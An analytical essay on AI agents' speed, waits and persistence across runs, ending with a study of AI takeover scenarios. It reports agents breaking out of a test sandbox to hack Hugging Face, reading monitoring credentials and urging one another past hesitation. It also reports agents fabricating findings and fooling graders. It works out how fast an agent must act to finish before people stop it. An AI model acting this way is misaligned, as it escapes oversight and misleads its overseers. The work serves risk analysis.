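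There is little sign that GPT-5 needed fewer experiments than people. Olsen and colleagues set the previous record in *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations* (2025) after testing 1,231 mixtures, about a thirtieth as many as GPT-5 did. The comparison is rough, because they aimed to reduce the cost of the added chemicals rather than the total cost. GPT-5 also got their paper, internet access and data-analysis tools before the fourth round, when its results improved sharply, so some of its success rests on their experiments. But before it saw the paper, GPT-5 had already suggested several of the ingredients that the paper found to be important.

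In Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, credits the model's breakthrough to the fact "that it could run experiments" rather than to its intelligence. He has an interest in saying so, because Ginkgo sells autonomous laboratories. He also proposes having a hundred AI scientists pursue different hypotheses and share their raw data every day, whereas laboratories now share findings through papers every year or two. That would shorten the wait for other scientists' results, which comes from how they publish rather than from chemistry.

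A model can also be the slow part of a laboratory. In early tests with *Labference* (2026), a set of tasks for laboratory robots, a system driven by a GPT model took about 30 minutes of computing per trial, while the robot's movements took about 50 seconds. The system chose correctly in all ten trials and completed eight. In that laboratory, a model that ran ten times faster would cut the time per trial to about an eighth.

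Even a quick experiment may not provide the information needed for the next step. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that a measurement shows whether a result occurred, not whether the model's explanation of it is right. Smith and colleagues found GPT-5's explanations for its best mixtures plausible but in need of further experiments. When they tried one of the mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six reached levels high enough to see with a standard test. A plan that relied on the explanations would need more rounds to check them.

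### What remains of each kind of wait

The table applies these methods to the external clocks in the previous section.

| Kind of wait | What planning can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| People's replies | Ask several people at once, act on likely answers, or use a supplier whose software replies | The reply of anyone whose consent the plan needs |
| Transactions and official procedures | Start early and run them alongside other steps | The waiting period or cut-off time, unless the agent breaks the rules |
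| Deliveries and building | Order before the details are final, or use a digital substitute | Making and moving anything that has to be physical |
| Biological and chemical processes | Test many conditions per round, choose better tests, and reuse existing data and simulations | The length of one round times the number of rounds that depend on each other |
| Long computations | Add processors, or test a smaller version first | The steps that must run in order |
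| Fixed dates | Prepare in advance | The whole wait |

Better planning shortens waits for people's replies and deliveries the most, because an agent can often choose a different person or product. For official procedures, the agent can mostly just do other work during the wait. Biological waits can overlap within a round, but not between rounds that depend on each other. If the agent in the earlier cell-culture example could plan three of its five rounds in advance and run them together, the project would take six weeks instead of ten.

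## Whether one run can last through the waits

Under Premise 4, a run can last as long as its plan, including the waits. In the original conference plan, an agent with a *k* of 50 spends more than 98% of its nine-day run waiting. Whether the run can last that long depends on what might end it and on what the system does with the agent during the waits.

### What a wait uses up

An operator can limit a run's clock time or its tokens. A run can also end when the money runs out, when a person shuts it down, or when the agent fills its context window, which is the amount of text a model can read at once. The table shows how waiting affects each limit, assuming the agent uses 500 tokens each time it checks for a reply.

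| What ends the run | What a wait does | In the conference example |
|---|---|---|
| Clock limit | Uses it up hour for hour | A seven-day limit, like the one on Epoch AI's leaderboard, would end the run 51 hours early |
| Token budget | Uses very little, unless the agent keeps checking | 108,000 tokens for hourly checks, 6.5 million for a check every minute |
| Full working memory | Fills it with the results of the checks | The same, unless the system discards old checks |
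| Money | Rent, wages and fees still fall due | Little, unless the venue charges for holding a date |
| A person stopping the run | Gives people longer to notice | Nine days instead of three hours |

Work fills the context window much faster than waiting does. If a human team would have needed 8,000 hours for the Bun port, the agents wrote about 86,000 tokens for each human-hour they replaced. At that rate, the conference's 160 hours of desk work would take about 14 million tokens, or 14 full million-token context windows. The true figure could be much lower, because much of the output in the Bun port was review. But work that takes people a month would probably overflow one context window even if the agent never had to wait.

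### How agents wait

The simplest method is to keep the run open. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. An agent can poll, pausing for a fixed interval between checks, or it can name a condition, such as a new message arriving, and resume when that condition is met. Frequent checks let an agent react sooner but use more tokens.

Agents have been surprisingly bad at waiting. According to Microsoft Research's *Tell me when*, an agent that has to watch for an email either gives up after a few attempts or checks so often that it fills its context window. Microsoft's SentinelStep guesses a sensible interval between checks for the task and adjusts it during the wait. It also saves the agent's state after the first check and restores it for each later check, so old checks don't build up in the context window.

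SentinelStep raised the success rate on one-hour waits from 5.6% to 33.3%, and on two-hour waits from 5.6% to 38.9%. These percentages match one, six and seven successes out of 18, so the test may have been small. Even with SentinelStep, most two-hour waits failed, and the conference needs several 24-hour waits.

Other systems shut the agent off and wake it on a schedule. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes personal agents with lasting memory and scheduled tasks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a user asked his agent to get some clothes dry-cleaned. The agent arranged the pickup with the cleaner by email, watched a doorbell camera until someone came, and told him when the job was done.

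A system can also close the instance and start a new one later from written notes. The wait can then be any length, but the new instance has only the notes as a record of the earlier work.

### Whether agents know how long they have waited

A language model has no internal clock. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) distinguishes the time a model spends generating text from the time it spends on standby. While generating, a model could in theory estimate elapsed time from the number of tokens it has written. After a standby, it can infer the length of the wait only from its next input, for example from a timestamp.

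*ChronoState* (2026), summarizing earlier research, says that agents that misjudge how much time has passed either rely on old information or repeat checks they don't need. An agent that resumes after nine days may treat a venue's expired quote as current. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found that agents' decisions about when to use a tool again poorly matched the time elapsed, and that timestamps alone didn't solve the problem.

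*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three recent agents on 222 tasks, asking each to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times longer and Fable only 1.9 times longer.

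In 14 of 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed, the agent seemed to finish early and then paused itself until the time was up. That is wasteful if the user wanted more work, but it shows that an agent can deliberately keep a run open.

The agents were good at estimating afterwards how long they had worked when their records contained clues such as timestamps. With these clues, Sol's typical error was 7%. Without them, its estimates were typically off by a factor of 5.4, and the other two agents' by about 2.6. Short exam questions caused most of Sol's and Astra's errors. So an agent can keep track of time if the system shows it a clock, but only four of the 222 tasks involved requests longer than 8.3 hours, and none tested waits of several days for other people.

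Time limits may already affect how some agents behave. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a 2026 investigation by Von Arx and colleagues into agents believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs. The agents reportedly used an outside "heartbeat" signal to find out when their runs would end, and used public wikis to share information between runs.

### Shops that run for months

Anthropic's Project Vend is a well-known case of an agent dealing with people over a long period. In early 2025, Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Al-Sibai, a reporter for Futurism, writes that the experiment lasted a month. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack, an office messaging service. It had to email Andon Labs to get the shop restocked, and Andon Labs also posed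 as its wholesaler.

Anthropic describes Claudius as one instance "running for a long period of time", but the shop's full history wouldn't fit in the model's context window, so Claudius kept notes on things like its cash balance. The run could also end for lack of money, since under the instructions quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

The shop lasted the month but lost money, and some of Claudius's failures look like failures of memory. After an employee questioned a staff discount in a shop whose customers were nearly all staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. On 31 March it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and by the next morning it was promising to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It recovered after recording in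 its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security team that had never happened. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or how it ended.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer Claude models ran the shop. They had customer records, a tool for setting reminders, and instructions to check prices and delivery times before promising anything. Delivery estimates became longer and more realistic, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Quiet nights were still a problem. Claudius now had an AI manager, and staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". One message gave the session's length as 12 hours and 47 minutes. Until firmer instructions stopped them, the agents filled the wait by generating tokens that did nothing for the shop.

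In June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the vending business had done so well after six months that it became a bit boring. He sells this kind of experiment, though, and Anthropic reported in December 2025 that the agents still needed a great deal of human support.

Andon Labs then tried a larger shop with longer commitments. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the lab gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna hired staff but made mistakes in their schedules and placed large orders the shop didn't need.

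The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports a clearer failure of memory. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it for months, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It fired the worker only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. The policy was still on file, but nothing had prompted Luna to read it.

### The AI Village

The AI Village, run by the research group AI Digest, gives agents from several companies their own computers, internet access, a group chat and open-ended goals. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that 19 models worked on 16 goals between April and December 2025, each lasting 20 to 80 hours. The agents ran for two hours each weekday at first and later for four. At four hours each weekday, an 80-hour goal takes four weeks, so the agents are active about 12% of the time. Kozobarich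 reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that 27 agents were running eight hours a day by 2026.

On this schedule, an agent uses no tokens while it waits. If someone replies overnight, the agent finds the answer at its next session. The Village can also shut an agent down indefinitely and later bring it back with its memory intact. Agents that worked this way got 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park, with help from people in the chat, and later recruited 39 participants for an experiment without that help. Tekofsky says that in a few trials a single agent was about as effective as the whole group, which suggests that the results didn't depend on having many copies.

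The agents did worse when they had nothing to do during a session. Claude Sonnet 4.5 quit 80 minutes early after several broken sessions, and the organisers added an automatic nudge for idle agents. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) describes how GPT-5.4 kept busy during the 2026 fundraiser by repeatedly searching the Village's history. The agents raised $510, compared with about $2,000 raised by far less capable agents a year earlier. AI Village attributes the drop mainly to people losing interest, since viewers had been the main donors.

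Notes gave the agents continuity but distorted some of what they passed on. A Village agent takes one action at a time, and after 40 actions it has to decide what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it. Kozobarich observes that in this process the agents tend to keep their conclusions and lose the doubts attached to them.

In one case, Gemini 3.1 noticed that agents on a message board were only talking to one another, and listed the threads to avoid. When it condensed its notes, it replaced the list with a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". In another case, the charity Heifer International politely declined a tool for checking who qualified for benefits. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful, and later told other organisations that Heifer was using it to check more than 100 million people.

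### Whether a resumed run is still one run

A nine-day wait hardly matters if a system saves everything the agent has read and written and loads it again afterwards. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* points out that current models are "in some sense stateless", because they only process their current input. Given the same text, a model would therefore continue much as if it had never been paused, except that it would lack the current date.

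Notes are a harder case, because they replace most of that text with a summary. It is arguably still one run, because the model, the record and the task are the same. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) goes further and defines an agent by its stored identity, memory and code, so it could survive even a change of model. By that standard, Claudius remained one agent when Anthropic replaced Sonnet 3.7. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which considers who is liable for what an agent does, compares the question to theories that base personal identity on psychological continuity rather than on having the same body.

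The single-run argument requires the new instance to pursue the old one's goal, which is more specific than identity. Agents also write summaries during long runs, when they condense their memory to make room, so a plan of this size may raise the same problem even without a wait.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) gives the best evidence that a resumed agent can lose something as basic as its role. It investigates an agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5. The software gave the model a description of Paul's role when a session started but not when it resumed. When the researchers reproduced this, the model answered as Claude 17 times and as Paul once, although it remembered having been Paul. When they supplied the description every time, it answered as Paul in all 17 cases.

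Goals may work in a similar way to roles. AI Village puts a reminder of the current goal in every agent's instructions, so its agents never have to recover the goal from their own notes. Project Vend's agents also had standing instructions. These cases show that a new instance will take up a goal that people give it, but they provide little evidence about whether it would take up a goal that an earlier instance formed on its own.

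Whether a new instance would share such a goal depends largely on where the goal comes from. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, Matt imagines training a capable planner to answer only "blah" whenever its prompt contains that word. He thinks the model would learn a simple separate rule for those prompts and follow it without planning. His partner replies that the same weights produce every token, which is some reason to expect the same reasoning everywhere. He accepts Matt's prediction for a single word but not for more complex behaviour. If the partner is right about goals, a new instance might arrive at the old one's goal without any notes, since it has the same weights. If Matt is right, something in the first run may have produced the goal, and the notes would have to recreate it.

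### What each answer does to the argument

If an instance resumed from notes reliably takes up the same goal, premise 4 is easy to meet, because a run can then last for months. But the agent's speed then matters much less, since a slow agent could carry out the same plan over many sessions. Under Matt's distinction, a long takeover would need many instances to share a goal, but that would no longer be much comfort.

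If new instances often don't take up the goal, every wait that closes the instance puts the plan at risk. Suppose each new instance adopts the goal 90% of the time. A plan with five such breaks then keeps its goal 59% of the time, and one with fifty breaks about 0.5% of the time. At 99%, the plan with fifty breaks keeps its goal about 60% of the time. These probabilities are invented, and the calculation treats the breaks as independent, although notes that persuade one instance would probably persuade the next. The notes also have to state the goal clearly enough for a new instance to follow, so anyone else who reads them would have evidence of it.

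Redwood Research thinks goals could spread between instances in other ways. An instance that developed an ambitious goal might alter other instances' memory files or instructions, or leave traces in shared code. Redwood considers this the most plausible near-term route to consistently hostile AI, but still quite unlikely because current models are too unreliable and too poor at secrecy and long-term planning.

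An agent that can save its whole record and sleep can get through breaks, provided nobody limits the run's clock time and the work fits in its memory. Faster thinking doesn't help with either condition, nor does it stop an agent from losing coherence over a long run. An agent that expects its run to end soon may also behave differently. Redwood Research suggests that an AI whose goals concern only its current task or instance might accept a higher risk of getting caught, because it can't wait for a better opportunity. Such an agent would probably prefer a plan with no long waits, even if it was less likely to work.

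## Plans carried out entirely on computers and how fast people respond

A run is shortest when *E*, the time spent waiting on the outside world, is close to zero. Plans that an agent can carry out entirely on computers come closest to that, and breaking into computer networks is the best-documented example. An intruder doesn't wait for permission, as a conference organiser must when booking a venue. Cyberattacks also have a deadline that the conference didn't, because the attacker has to finish before somebody stops the attack.

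### A simulated attack with no defenders

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has an exercise called The Last Ones, in which an agent attacks a simulated company network. The attack takes 32 steps to gain control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second exercise, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

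AISI reports how many tokens the agents used but not how long they took, so *k* can't be calculated from this exercise. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. An agent writing at 52.8 tokens a second, the standard speed of Claude Opus 5, would write 3.8 million tokens in the person's 20 hours. If it used all 100 million and wrote more than about 4% of them, it would take longer than the person. Agents usually read far more than they write, so the attempts could have been faster or slower than a person.

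AISI's shorter tasks are more informative. Six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, though AISI timed experts on only a few. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Writing that many tokens at Opus 5's speed would take 13 hours, but if the agent wrote only a tenth of them, it would take 1.3 hours. That would make the agent about six times as fast as the expert, or somewhat less once reading time is included. Other researchers measured similar speeds on office work.

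The exercises are easier than real attacks because the agent starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and setting off an alarm has no penalty. The agent can therefore retry, and a model that succeeds 60% of the time has a 94% chance of at least one success in three attempts. In a real network, the first failed attempt might warn the defenders. AISI says its results don't show how well the models would do against defended systems.

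### What people still did in a real campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work and said that it made thousands of requests at its busiest, often several a second.

People chose the targets and built the system that directed the agents. They also made four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have logins that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

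If people took as long as before to do the remaining 10 to 20% of the work, Amdahl's law limits the whole campaign to at most 5 to 10 times its old speed. This limit is rough because Anthropic estimated the share of the work, not of the time.

An AI-assisted attack can still take weeks when a person runs it. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* describes a campaign of about seven weeks in which one operator used two AI systems against nine Mexican government targets. According to the report, an operation of that size had previously needed a team.

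### Speed without thought

Very fast attacks existed long before AI agents. On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer spread across the internet by copying itself from one computer to another. The number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first, and within ten minutes Slammer had reached more than 90% of the machines it could infect, at least 75,000 in all. It was 376 bytes long, about as much text as a short paragraph, and it made no decisions.

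No team of people could have responded in ten minutes, especially on a Saturday. But the worm could do only one thing, and network operators were blocking its traffic within hours. Microsoft had also published a fix for the flaw six months earlier, so the worm infected only machines whose owners hadn't installed it.

Whoever wrote the Slammer worm did all the thinking before releasing it, so its spread didn't depend on thinking speed. An agent could also do most of its planning before taking any step that other people might notice. Only the work after that step would have to happen faster than defenders could respond.

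### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some of them got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their tasks. OpenAI's technical report gives the times of these events in UTC.

| When | What happened |
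|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face logins and shares them |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent first runs its own command on a Hugging Face server |
| Early on 12 July | Agents have administrator-level control in several groups of servers |
| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends |
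| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

The agents took 88 hours to get from the internet to their first command on a Hugging Face server. They then needed less than 13 hours to gain control in several groups of servers. Rapid7, which sells security services, says many firms' procedures still assume there will be time between the stages of an attack. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but 13 hours, much of it on a Saturday night, leaves little time to organize a response.

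*k* cannot be calculated for the attack, because there is no estimate of how long skilled people would have needed. The agents' combined pace was not especially high. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 actions for 11 July, the busiest day, or about one every 11 seconds across all the agents. Hugging Face could count only the actions it could reconstruct, so the agents probably did much more elsewhere.

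Fortune (2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed. The agents got through by trying many things and replacing failed attempts quickly.

### How long people took to step in

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled later alerts didn't understand why this mattered. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.

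The activity continued until the agents overloaded an internal service on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, fixed the weakness it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

On 27 June, people had an alert and some of the facts, but they misjudged the situation. A quicker alarm wouldn't have changed their decision. For most of this period, the response was slow because people didn't recognise the danger.

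The response on 19 July was quicker. The first alert arrived at 12:03, which was 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later. In that time, the agents gained administrator control of one group of OpenAI's servers and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that these included credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. An agent trying to avoid detection might use such credentials to weaken the monitoring and gain more time.

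An agent solved one of the hacking tasks at 17:34, three minutes before staff began to stop the runs. In five and a half hours, an agent working 8.5 times as fast as a person would do about 47 human-hours of work, more than a working week.

These three OpenAI alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, all came at a weekend, as did most of the attack on Hugging Face. Time off work slows a plan that needs people's replies but helps one they would want to stop. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* says Hugging Face's detection system spotted the attack, and advises firms to set up and practise their response to alerts.

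Stopping the agents altogether took longer than stopping the test runs. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that all work with the model family was shut down, but it found another version still in use on 29 July.

The slowest response was to an incident in Australia. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August but reported it to the Australian government only on 10 September, 12 weeks after the access. The government had to rely on OpenAI to tell it, so its response time was 12 weeks, far longer than an agent would need to carry out a plan in one run.

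### How fast an agent has to be

The earlier formula gives the length of a run. It can also give the speed an agent needs to finish before people stop it. Let *R* be the time between the agent's first noticeable step and the moment people stop it. Let *W* and *E* now cover only the work and waiting after that step. The plan finishes in time if *W*/*k* + *E* is less than *R*, so the agent needs a *k* greater than

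*W* ÷ (*R* − *E*)

The table gives this minimum for two plans that involve no waiting. One has 167 human-hours of work left, which METR counts as a month. The other has 20 human-hours left, AISI's estimate for The Last Ones.

| Time until people stop the agent | Minimum *k* for 167 human-hours | Minimum *k* for 20 human-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 11.7 days, from the agents reaching the internet to OpenAI stopping the first runs | 0.6 | 0.07 |
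| One day | 7 | 0.8 |
| 5.6 hours, from OpenAI's alert on 19 July to the first runs being stopped | 30 | 3.6 |
| One hour | 167 | 20 |

When people take 11.7 days to respond, an agent that works around the clock can do a month's work in that time without working faster than a person. Its speed starts to matter when people respond within about a day. The 8.5-fold speed-up that Wang and colleagues measured on office tasks would be enough for the larger plan if people took a day to respond, but not if they took 5.6 hours. If they responded within an hour, even the highest estimate for Epoch AI's gotree run, a *k* of 49, would be enough only for the smaller plan.

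Waits on the outside world make the deadline much harder to meet. If a plan has even one 24-hour wait after its first noticeable step, and people respond within a day, the agent can't finish in time however fast it works. An agent that expects a quick response would therefore do better to finish all its waiting before that step, while its actions still look harmless.

These figures assume that the agent makes no mistakes that slow it down and that people respond only after they see something suspicious. Someone who reads the agent's reasoning might notice the plan before the agent acts on it, and the response would then start much earlier.

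### Hundreds of agents, not one

METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. The attack is therefore better evidence of what many agents can do in parallel than of how fast one agent can work in a single run.

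Some individual runs seem to have been long. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the answers to their own tasks, because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found them. The extra work did not improve their scores.

The message board helped by letting agents use what others had found instead of repeating the search. One agent found the 14 logins, and agents in other runs could then use them. But working together also caused delays. One agent asked the others to hold off while it prepared its next step, and they discussed waiting for its permission. Another complained that a fellow agent was blocking its work and ignoring requests to pause. A single agent would have avoided these delays but would have had to make every discovery itself.

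According to OpenAI, some agents also stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and information for the group, which they sometimes called a "swarm". One agent paused because it recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

Unlike the agents in Anthropic's shops and the AI Village, the agents that attacked Hugging Face took up aims that nobody had assigned, which they got from notes left by other agents. This is relevant to whether a long plan can pass from one instance to another.

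This is still a fairly special case. The agents were running at the same time, had similar tasks and came from only two models, one of which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed, so most of the agents had the same reason to look for help. It is much harder to say whether an instance started weeks later, with a different user and an ordinary task, would join in.

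### Defence at machine speed

Defenders can use fast software too. Hugging Face says that its own AI-assisted monitoring first flagged the attack by connecting signals that looked minor on their own. It then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying that thousands of failed attempts had hidden the successful path and that reconstructing the attack by hand was impractical.

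The defenders had one delay that the attackers didn't. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models for the analysis, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers. It advises other firms to have such a model ready before an attack.

OpenAI has since expanded a monitoring system that reads its agents' reasoning and actions. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging worrying activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. That would bring *R* down to about an hour, the bottom row of the table, if the system flagged the activity immediately.

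OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI is assessing its own product, which it built knowing what had happened. The system also depends on agents writing down their intentions. These agents did so very openly, and OpenAI found little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers, though some tried to fool the automated graders. An agent planning a takeover would have much more reason to hide its reasoning.

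Monitoring speeds up only part of the response. Someone still has to decide what an alert means, as the staff on call did on 27 June, and then find and stop every copy. By the logic of Amdahl's law, instant detection can't bring *R* below the time those steps take. OpenAI is working on tools that would end a test automatically if the people alerted don't answer quickly. Removing people from the decision would make the defence faster, but false alarms would then stop legitimate work.

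Simple rules can also react quickly without any thinking, as Slammer did when it attacked. Kaspersky points out that legitimate users hardly ever cause hundreds of failed logins on four different systems within ten minutes, and suggests automatically blocking or slowing down accounts that do. The faster an agent tries things, the sooner it sets off such a rule. To avoid notice, it may have to act about as slowly as a person, which would bring its *k* for those steps close to 1, however fast it thinks.

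### A break-in is not a takeover

None of these events came close to a takeover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test. They also copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for several internal systems, and an agent with other aims could have used those differently.

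People could also undo most of what the agents had done, though only after the attack had succeeded. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI stopped the tests, removed the accounts the agents had created and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

The result of a takeover-scale plan would have to survive people's attempts to reverse it. That probably means controlling things that people can't simply switch off or replace, many of which are physical or depend on other people's cooperation. So even if a plan consists almost entirely of computer work until the break-in succeeds, most of the waiting may still come afterward.

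## Timelines in published takeover scenarios

Several people who take the risk of an AI takeover seriously have written stories about how one might happen. Because the stories are fiction, they can't show that any plan would work. But their writers wanted plausible accounts of AIs that win, so the delays they kept are probably ones they thought even a very capable AI would face. The length of a run is the AI's own work divided by its speed, plus its waits on the outside world. Applying this formula to each story shows how much the story depends on fast thinking.

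### A week's wait for one delivery

Yudkowsky (2008) gave the shortest timeline, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He imagined a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person. Once it can solve a certain problem in molecular design, it sends an order to a laboratory and waits for a courier to bring the result. He guessed that this might take about a week.

In that week, the fast mind has the equivalent of about 19,000 years to think. A century of non-stop thought takes it only 53 minutes, so it probably spends very little of the week on the design and nearly all of it waiting.

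If the design is easy enough, a much slower mind would do almost as well. Suppose it takes a year of non-stop thought. A mind with a *k* of a million finishes in 32 seconds, and one with a *k* of 50 finishes in about a week. Delivery takes another week, so the slower mind gets its order after two weeks instead of one. But if the design takes a century of thought, the slower mind needs two years before it can place the order.

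Yudkowsky suggested that the week might be shortened if he had thousands of years to think of a better way, or if the AI paid for faster delivery, but he said he didn't know. The week covers only the time until the first delivery, which gives the AI simple tools. The whole plan up to that point could be done in one run of one mind, and that run would just about fit the seven-day limit on Epoch AI's leaderboard.

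### Sable's first night

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a longer story in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's commercial study guide to the book, the story begins when a company called Galvanic tests a new AI, Sable, by running it for 16 hours on 200,000 chips to solve hard mathematical problems. Sable has a long-term memory, works better on more machines and reasons in vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of words.

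AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a retelling, quotes the figures for one night of Sable's thinking. Sable thinks a hundred vectors a second on each of 200,000 chips, or over a trillion that night. If each vector were worth one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all.

Most of those 14,000 years come from the number of chips, which is 200,000. The total is right only if each chip produces a hundred vectors a second, or 5.76 million over the night. At 200 words a minute, the human rate used for the book's figure, a person would need 480 hours for that many words. A single chip's line of thought is therefore 30 times as fast as a person's.

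Even one such line of thought does nearly three of METR's 167-hour months of work in a night. That speed is now ordinary. A hundred words a second is about 133 tokens a second, roughly what Claude Opus 5 writes in its fast mode. The comparison may understate how fast Sable thinks, because a vector can carry more than a word. But using Steinhardt's figure of 380 words a minute for human thought would lower Sable's *k* to about 16.

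The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* reports a far larger figure from the book's general argument, that a machine could do a thousand years of human thinking in a month. For a single mind, that would be a *k* of 12,000, or 400 times Sable's speed per chip. Sable's story doesn't depend on this figure, which comes with a comparison of transistors and synapses, the kind of reasoning from hardware that Erdil rejected.

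After the first night, Sable has to work through people. In The Spectator's outline, which gives no dates, Sable escapes, attracts human followers, funds criminals who work for it and sets up a laboratory in a remote barn, using money from someone it has manipulated. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) likewise says that AIs might at first act through people they pay, persuade or blackmail. Sable's speed doesn't determine how long it takes to recruit helpers and equip a building. If that stretch lasted only eight weeks, Sable's 16-hour run would be about 1% of the total.

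The waits get shorter again near the end, when Sable has its own factories, its generators copy themselves every hour, and it no longer depends on suppliers or recruits.

### Nearly three years in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most carefully dated story. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI employee, and the blogger Scott Alexander helped write the text. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. They have since said that 2027 was the most likely year in their forecasts, but that their median dates were somewhat later.

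The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and has two endings. The table lists the main events of the "race" ending, in which the company keeps using an AI that its safety researchers suspect of working against them.

| Date | What happens | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 do AI research at about 50 times human speed | The AI's own work, and processors for its experiments |
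| October 2027 | The press reports the researchers' suspicions, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | People's decisions |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 completes its successor, Agent-5, which is secretly loyal to it | The AI's own work |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 advises senior officials and gains more freedom to act | People's trust |
| 2028 | Agent-5 directs the building of factories, which make a million robots a month by the end of the year | Construction |
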